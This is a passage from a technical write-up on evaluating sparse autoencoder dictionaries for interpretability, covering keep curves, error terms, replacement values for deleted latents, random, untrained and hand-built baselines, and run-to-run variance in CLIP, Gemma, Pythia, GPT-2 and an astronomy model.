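An experiment in *Beyond Interpretability*, which steers CLIP without labels, suggests that this balance matters. The researchers replaced CLIP's class token at the last layer with its reconstruction from a TopK dictionary. In a second version, they multiplied the active latents by 1.5 before decoding but left the offset unchanged. The table shows the change from CLIP's original accuracy, in percentage points, for models that split images into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide.

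| Dataset | Reconstruction, 32 / 16 | Latents × 1.5, 32 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | −2.85 / −0.54 | +1.62 / +2.85 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | −3.68 / −3.63 | −2.35 / −1.78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −20.31 / −6.24 | −17.15 / −2.27 |

Plain reconstruction lowered accuracy in all six cases. Scaling the latents always gave higher accuracy than plain reconstruction, by 1.3 to 4.5 points, but beat the original model only on CIFAR-100. The extra vector length can't explain much of this gain, since CLIP's final comparison ignores length. Scaling probably helps because it reduces the offset's share of the reconstruction. The offset is close to the average image's activation, so reducing its share emphasises how an image differs from the average. Deleting latents increases the offset's share and makes those differences less prominent.

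An experimenter could test how much of a low score comes from shrinkage by scaling up the kept latents until their sum is as long as the sum of all the latents:

$$\hat{x}'_S = b_{\text{dec}} + s\sum_{i\in S} z_i v_i, \qquad s = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i} z_i v_i\big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{i\in S} z_i v_i\big\rVert}$$

For fur and ear, *s* is about 2.2. This restores the balance with the offset and doesn't use the label, but it raises the ear's strength from 3 to 6.7, which may itself be outside the normal range.

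### Zeros, averages and values from another input

Instead of zero, a deleted latent can take its average strength over a set of inputs. If $\bar z_i$ is that average, the partial reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x}_S = \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \bar z_i v_i\Big) + \sum_{i\in S}(z_i - \bar z_i)\,v_i$$

The part in brackets is the average reconstruction, so the curve starts from an average activation and each kept latent adds only its difference from its own average. A latent with the same strength on every input adds nothing. The activation is usually closer to a normal length, but an average activation may still not resemble any real one.

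The deleted latents can also take their values from a contrasting input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to estimate which latents make a language model choose "is" or "are". Swapping values between the two inputs changes only what differs between singular and plural.

The choice can change the answer. Suppose we keep only the ear in the cat picture and fill in the other latents in each of the three ways:

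| Deleted latents take | Fur | Collar | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | cat |
| Their average | 4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | cat |
| Their values in a picture of a dog | 6 | 2 | 4.2 | 5 | dog |

If the deleted latents are set to zero, the ear latent only has to produce some evidence for "cat", but if they take their values from the dog image, it has to outweigh the evidence for "dog". When no latents are kept, zeros and averages give every image the same answer, so accuracy is about chance, while values from a correctly classified dog image always give "dog", which is wrong for every cat image.

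To score a set of latents *C*, Marks and colleagues filled in averages and measured the share of the model's performance that the set recovers:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the model's average preference for the right verb form, *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. Computing the score prompt by prompt makes it unstable, because the denominator can be close to zero when the model has no clear preference. Accuracy doesn't require dividing by this quantity. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a follow-up on Gemma-2-2B, reports that for a set of about 1,000 latents and error terms, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when the researchers kept only prompts on which the model was confident. The set worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

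It is hard to predict which replacement does the most damage. In the follow-up, zeros and averages had similar effects when they replaced latents in short runs of layers, but zeros did more harm when they replaced error terms. Yet when the researchers removed the error terms and restored the most important latents in later layers, they were surprised to find that the model did better with zeros. Li and Subramani repeated their deletion experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions as with zeros.

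### Adding the error term back

Some experimenters add the error term to the partial reconstruction. The activation is then

$$\hat{x}_S + (x - \hat{x}) = x - \sum_{i\notin S} z_i v_i$$

which is the original activation minus the deleted latents. For a removal curve this makes sense, because nothing changes except the latents under study. In a keep curve, it lets information reach the later layers without passing through any kept latent. A dictionary that reconstructed nothing would have an error term containing everything that varies between inputs, and could reach the original accuracy with no latents at all. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* makes the same objection: the worse the dictionary, the fewer latents it seems to need. An experimenter who adds the error term should therefore also report the accuracy at *n* = 0.

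Marks and colleagues had a good reason to include error terms. They placed dictionaries on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and on the main activation at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and these dictionaries left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. They treated each error term as a single component that a set could include. Fewer than 100 components then explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But an error term is a whole vector, so counting it as one component makes the dictionary look better than it is. Performance collapsed when they removed the error terms of the main activation, and it fell less when they removed those of the attention and MLP blocks.

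Deleting only a few important latents destroyed task performance even when all the error terms were kept, so the error terms weren't enough by themselves.

The follow-up on Gemma-2-2B suggests one way both can matter. Removing the main activation's error terms at the last token, in all but the last two layers, cut the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths brought it back to roughly 0.8. The earlier error terms seem to help the model compute those latents. These error terms may contain information that the dictionaries missed, or may only keep the activations within the range that later layers can handle.

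PatchSAE's full-dictionary accuracy suggests that the error term was absent, despite the footnote about adding a "reconstruction score". The 0.1% accuracy that Lim and colleagues measured with all latents off is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With the error term included, each image would still have had its own activation, and CLIP might have classified some of them correctly, but the error term might also contain nothing that CLIP can use without the latents. If the error term was absent, CLIP's correct classifications with ten latents did not depend on information that bypassed the dictionary. Rerunning the experiment with the error term added would produce a curve that ends at the original 68.25% and might start well above chance.

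## What do random, simple and hand-built dictionaries score?

A new linear classifier that uses only the best latent from a fully trained dictionary gets 72.1% right on two-class text tasks, 22 points better than guessing. On the same benchmark, the best single raw coordinate of the activations scores about 65%, and the best latent from a dictionary with a random decoder scores 66.9%. The fully trained dictionary beats these two baselines by only about 7 and 5 points.

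Keep curves need the same kinds of comparison. The first four references below should score lower than a good dictionary when few latents are kept, and the last should score higher.

| Reference | How to build it | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random latents | Draw *n* latents from the same dictionary, matched for how often they are active | Whether the ranking rule finds useful latents |
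| Random directions | Train the dictionary with its encoder or decoder fixed at random values | Whether learning the directions helps |
| Principal components | Keep *n* of the directions along which activations vary most | Whether the dictionary beats a much simpler method |
| Raw neurons | Keep *n* coordinates of the activation | Whether a change of directions helps at all |
| Labelled dictionary | Average the activations for each value of a known attribute | How much room for improvement is left |

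Matching for activity matters because latents drawn blindly are mostly inactive, as in PatchSAE's random masks.

Principal components and raw neurons have an advantage at large *n*. Karvonen and colleagues treat every principal component as a latent and use the mean activation as the offset, so the full set reconstructs the activations perfectly. Its keep curve would end at the original accuracy, which a sparse dictionary usually fails to reach. Any advantage of the sparse dictionary therefore has to appear at small *n*.

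### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

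A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction is above 0.8. In one version of the data all features were equally common, and in the other a few were common and most were rare.

| Design | Recovered, equally common | Recovered, mostly rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When most features were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones, and recovering those reduces the average error most. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance and recovered three of the 3,200 features. With 32 latents per dimension, a dictionary can approximate an activation in many ways that don't use the true features.

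The features in this test occur independently, unlike those in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a benchmark with correlated features, measuring recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. With *k* = 20, the four designs ranked in the same order by variance explained as by recovery, but the absolute values of variance explained were still misleading. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.32, while TopK explained 90% with an average similarity of 0.64.

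### Random directions in Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents, and trained three restricted versions of each design:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
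- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. The middle columns give sparse-probing accuracy.

| Version | Variance explained | One latent | Five latents | Editing score |
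|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 43.0% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 0.562 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

Freezing the decoder halves the variance explained but lowers accuracy by only 5 points with one latent and 8 points with five. Random dictionaries also did well on interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which texts activate that latent. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the fully trained one, compared with 50% for guessing.

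Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They say this is a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

The conclusion is sound, but saying that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With three runs per version, a test can easily miss a moderate difference, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the baselines are equally good.

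Two of the baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, so a dictionary with a frozen decoder can still learn good detectors in its encoder. The dictionary with a frozen encoder is the stricter control for probing, and it scores 63.8%, about the same as a raw coordinate. Training the encoder therefore seems to help.

The soft-frozen decoder has a different loophole. If *r* is a random starting direction and *f* is a useful direction perpendicular to it, the decoder can move to

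$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which meets the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *f*. Among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to *f* would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly. However, partial alignment may be enough to edit the model's output.

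### Would a random dictionary have a good keep curve?

Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure keep curves. Their editing test comes closest, because it decodes the altered latents and runs the rest of the model. It replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language people speak there. A trained mask selects which latents to replace, with no limit on how many, so many random directions can combine to produce the right change.

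A keep curve at *n* = 10 doesn't allow this. Suppose activations point in all directions equally often. The best of 73,728 random directions then captures about 0.9% of an activation's squared length. If we choose ten directions one at a time, each to fit what is left, they capture about

$$1 - (1 - 0.0087)^{10} \approx 8\%$$

Real activations are not spread evenly across directions. Drawing the frozen decoder's random directions to match this pattern raised the variance explained from 43% to 57%. Even so, the frozen-decoder dictionary should fall further behind the trained one in a keep curve at small *n* than in probing.

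The warning about choosing from a large dictionary still applies here. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will be more active on one class than on others by chance, and a class-level mask can select them. A random-direction dictionary would also help detect label leakage in class-level masks. If it also beat CLIP's original accuracy on satellite photographs, well-learned latents couldn't explain the improvement.

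Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with completely random ones at four layers of CLIP. They looked at the images that activated rare latents and found that the difference wasn't always clear. They didn't measure classification accuracy.

Concept bottleneck models have a related problem. Such a model scores an image on a list of concepts, such as "has wings", and a linear classifier predicts the class from those scores alone. High accuracy seems to show that the concepts are good, but random concepts can achieve it too. Let the rows of a matrix *C* be random directions, so that the concept scores are $s = Cx$. If there are at least as many concepts as dimensions, *C* almost certainly has full column rank, and for any class weights *w* we can find new weights *v* with

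$$v \cdot s = w \cdot x$$

For an activation with 768 numbers, 768 random concepts therefore allow the same accuracy as the activation itself. Limiting how many concepts can have a non-zero weight for each class mostly prevents this. With a limit of five, the best of the 768 random directions together typically capture only about 6% of the squared length of the *w* that a class needs. Restricting *n* in a keep curve has a similar purpose, so accuracy at *n* = 500 is weaker evidence than accuracy at *n* = 5.

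### Dictionaries for an untrained model

We can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on the same model with its initial random weights.

The trained model's dictionaries did much better than the untrained model's at sparse probing and at removing gender from a classifier of professions. The untrained model's dictionaries did about as well as its raw activations, or worse. On automated interpretability, the trained model's dictionaries were only slightly ahead, so latents that a language model can describe don't show that the network has learned anything.

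The networks also differ, which complicates the comparison. A probe on whole activations scores 94% in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one. The untrained model can score this high with random weights because different words still produce different activations, and the words alone often reveal a text's language or topic.

The untrained model's dictionaries scored higher only on the test of whether a class's latents are specific to that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the untrained model's probes are less accurate to begin with.

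This control suits tests that train a new classifier, but it is of little use for a keep curve on CLIP, because a CLIP with random weights would classify at chance with any dictionary.

### Fifteen dictionaries for a galaxy model

A single training run can also be misleading. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied AION-1, a model trained on astronomical images, spectra and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a mask that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting this mask by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the model's estimate of a typical galaxy's brightness by 79%.

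Kendiukhov tried to undo the damage by adding a fixed vector to the activations after the sixth of 12 layers. For each dictionary, he built the vector from latents that were much more active with the correct mask than with the shifted one. He scaled all the vectors to the same length and measured what share of the lost brightness each restored.

The 15 BatchTopK dictionaries restored between 26.0% and 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%. A random vector restored 13.4%. Subtracting the average activation under the shifted mask from the average under the correct one gave a vector that restored 64.3%, more than 13 of the 15 dictionaries. Principal components restored 68.1% to 73.4%, depending on the number used, and only one dictionary did better.

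Dictionaries with lower reconstruction error didn't restore more. The one that restored the most had the highest FVU of all 15, at 0.067, while the one with the lowest, 0.023, restored 53.5%. Across the 15, the correlation between FVU and the share restored was about +0.3, so dictionaries with larger errors did slightly better, if anything. Principal components had much larger errors than any dictionary, with FVUs between 0.149 and 0.350.

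For three dictionary sizes, Kendiukhov trained with *k* = 32 three times, changing only the random seed:

| Latents | Restored, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 0.049 |
| 8,192 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% | 0.031–0.032 |
| 32,768 | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% | 0.048–0.051 |

Task results can vary between runs even when reconstruction error is stable. The FVU hardly changes between runs, but the share restored varies by up to 18 points. In Gemma, the standard deviation between fully trained BatchTopK runs was also larger for one-latent probing (2.6 points) than for variance explained (0.1 points).

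If σ is the standard deviation between runs, and we train each of two designs *r* times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

In the table, σ is about 8.5 points. With one run per design, the standard error of the gap between two designs is 12 points, so a 10-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. Six runs of each design would make a 10-point gap twice its standard error.

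Kendiukhov tested added vectors in one layer of one model, and accuracy with few latents may vary less between runs. If Wang and colleagues trained a new dictionary for each of their three runs, then by the formula, sparsemax's 1.1-point lead over BatchTopK at *n* = 50 would be at least twice its standard error only if σ were below about 0.7 points.

### A dictionary built from known names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary by hand as an upper reference. They used GPT-2 Small and a name-tracking task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that solve this task and three facts those heads use: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

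Every possible value of these facts gets one latent. Its direction is the average activation of the prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each fact:

$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

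Makelov and colleagues tested reconstructions in groups of attention heads with a shared role. Let *M* be the model's average margin for the right name over the wrong one, which is about 3.3 in the untouched model. Their first test puts the reconstruction in place of the activation:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\hat{x})}{M(x)}$$

The second keeps only the error term, added to the average activation $\bar{x}$, and checks whether this does as much damage as using the average alone:

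$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\lvert M(\bar{x} + x - \hat{x}) - M(\bar{x})\rvert}{\lvert M(x) - M(\bar{x})\rvert}$$

Suppose the margin is 0.3 with the average activation and 0.9 when we add the error term. The error term then restores 0.6 of the 3.0 in margin that is lost by using the average, so the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

The hand-built reconstructions passed the tests of sufficiency and necessity for the task. ReLU dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences also did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the web text fitted the task poorly.

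The hand-built dictionary uses three latents per activation, so its sufficiency score is in effect a point on a keep curve at *n* = 3. The trained dictionaries could use all their active latents, which gives them an advantage in this comparison.

A further test did limit the number of latents, letting the experimenter remove one and add another to change a single fact, such as the recipient's name. Among dictionaries trained on the task, ReLU ones did much worse than the hand-built dictionary, while Gated and especially TopK ones came close to it. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse than the trained ones. This supports the expectation that random directions fail when only a few latents are available, although the models and tasks differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues.

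The result was less encouraging for a small model and TopK dictionaries both trained on the same children's stories. Changing up to eight latents didn't reproduce the full effect of the hand-built vectors.

The hand-built dictionary has an advantage because the experimenter looks up the names in each prompt and adds the matching vectors. The reconstruction therefore contains the recipient's name even if the original activation didn't. A similar dictionary for CLIP would replace each image's activation with the average for its true class. This would be a useful reference for class-level masks because it would show how much accuracy the label alone can supply.

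The hand-built dictionary's score is not a strict upper limit. Makelov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with about 100,000 latents could have a latent for every combination of the three facts. It would represent each prompt almost perfectly with a single latent and beat the hand-built dictionary at *n* = 1, but the experimenter couldn't change the recipient's name without replacing the whole reconstruction.
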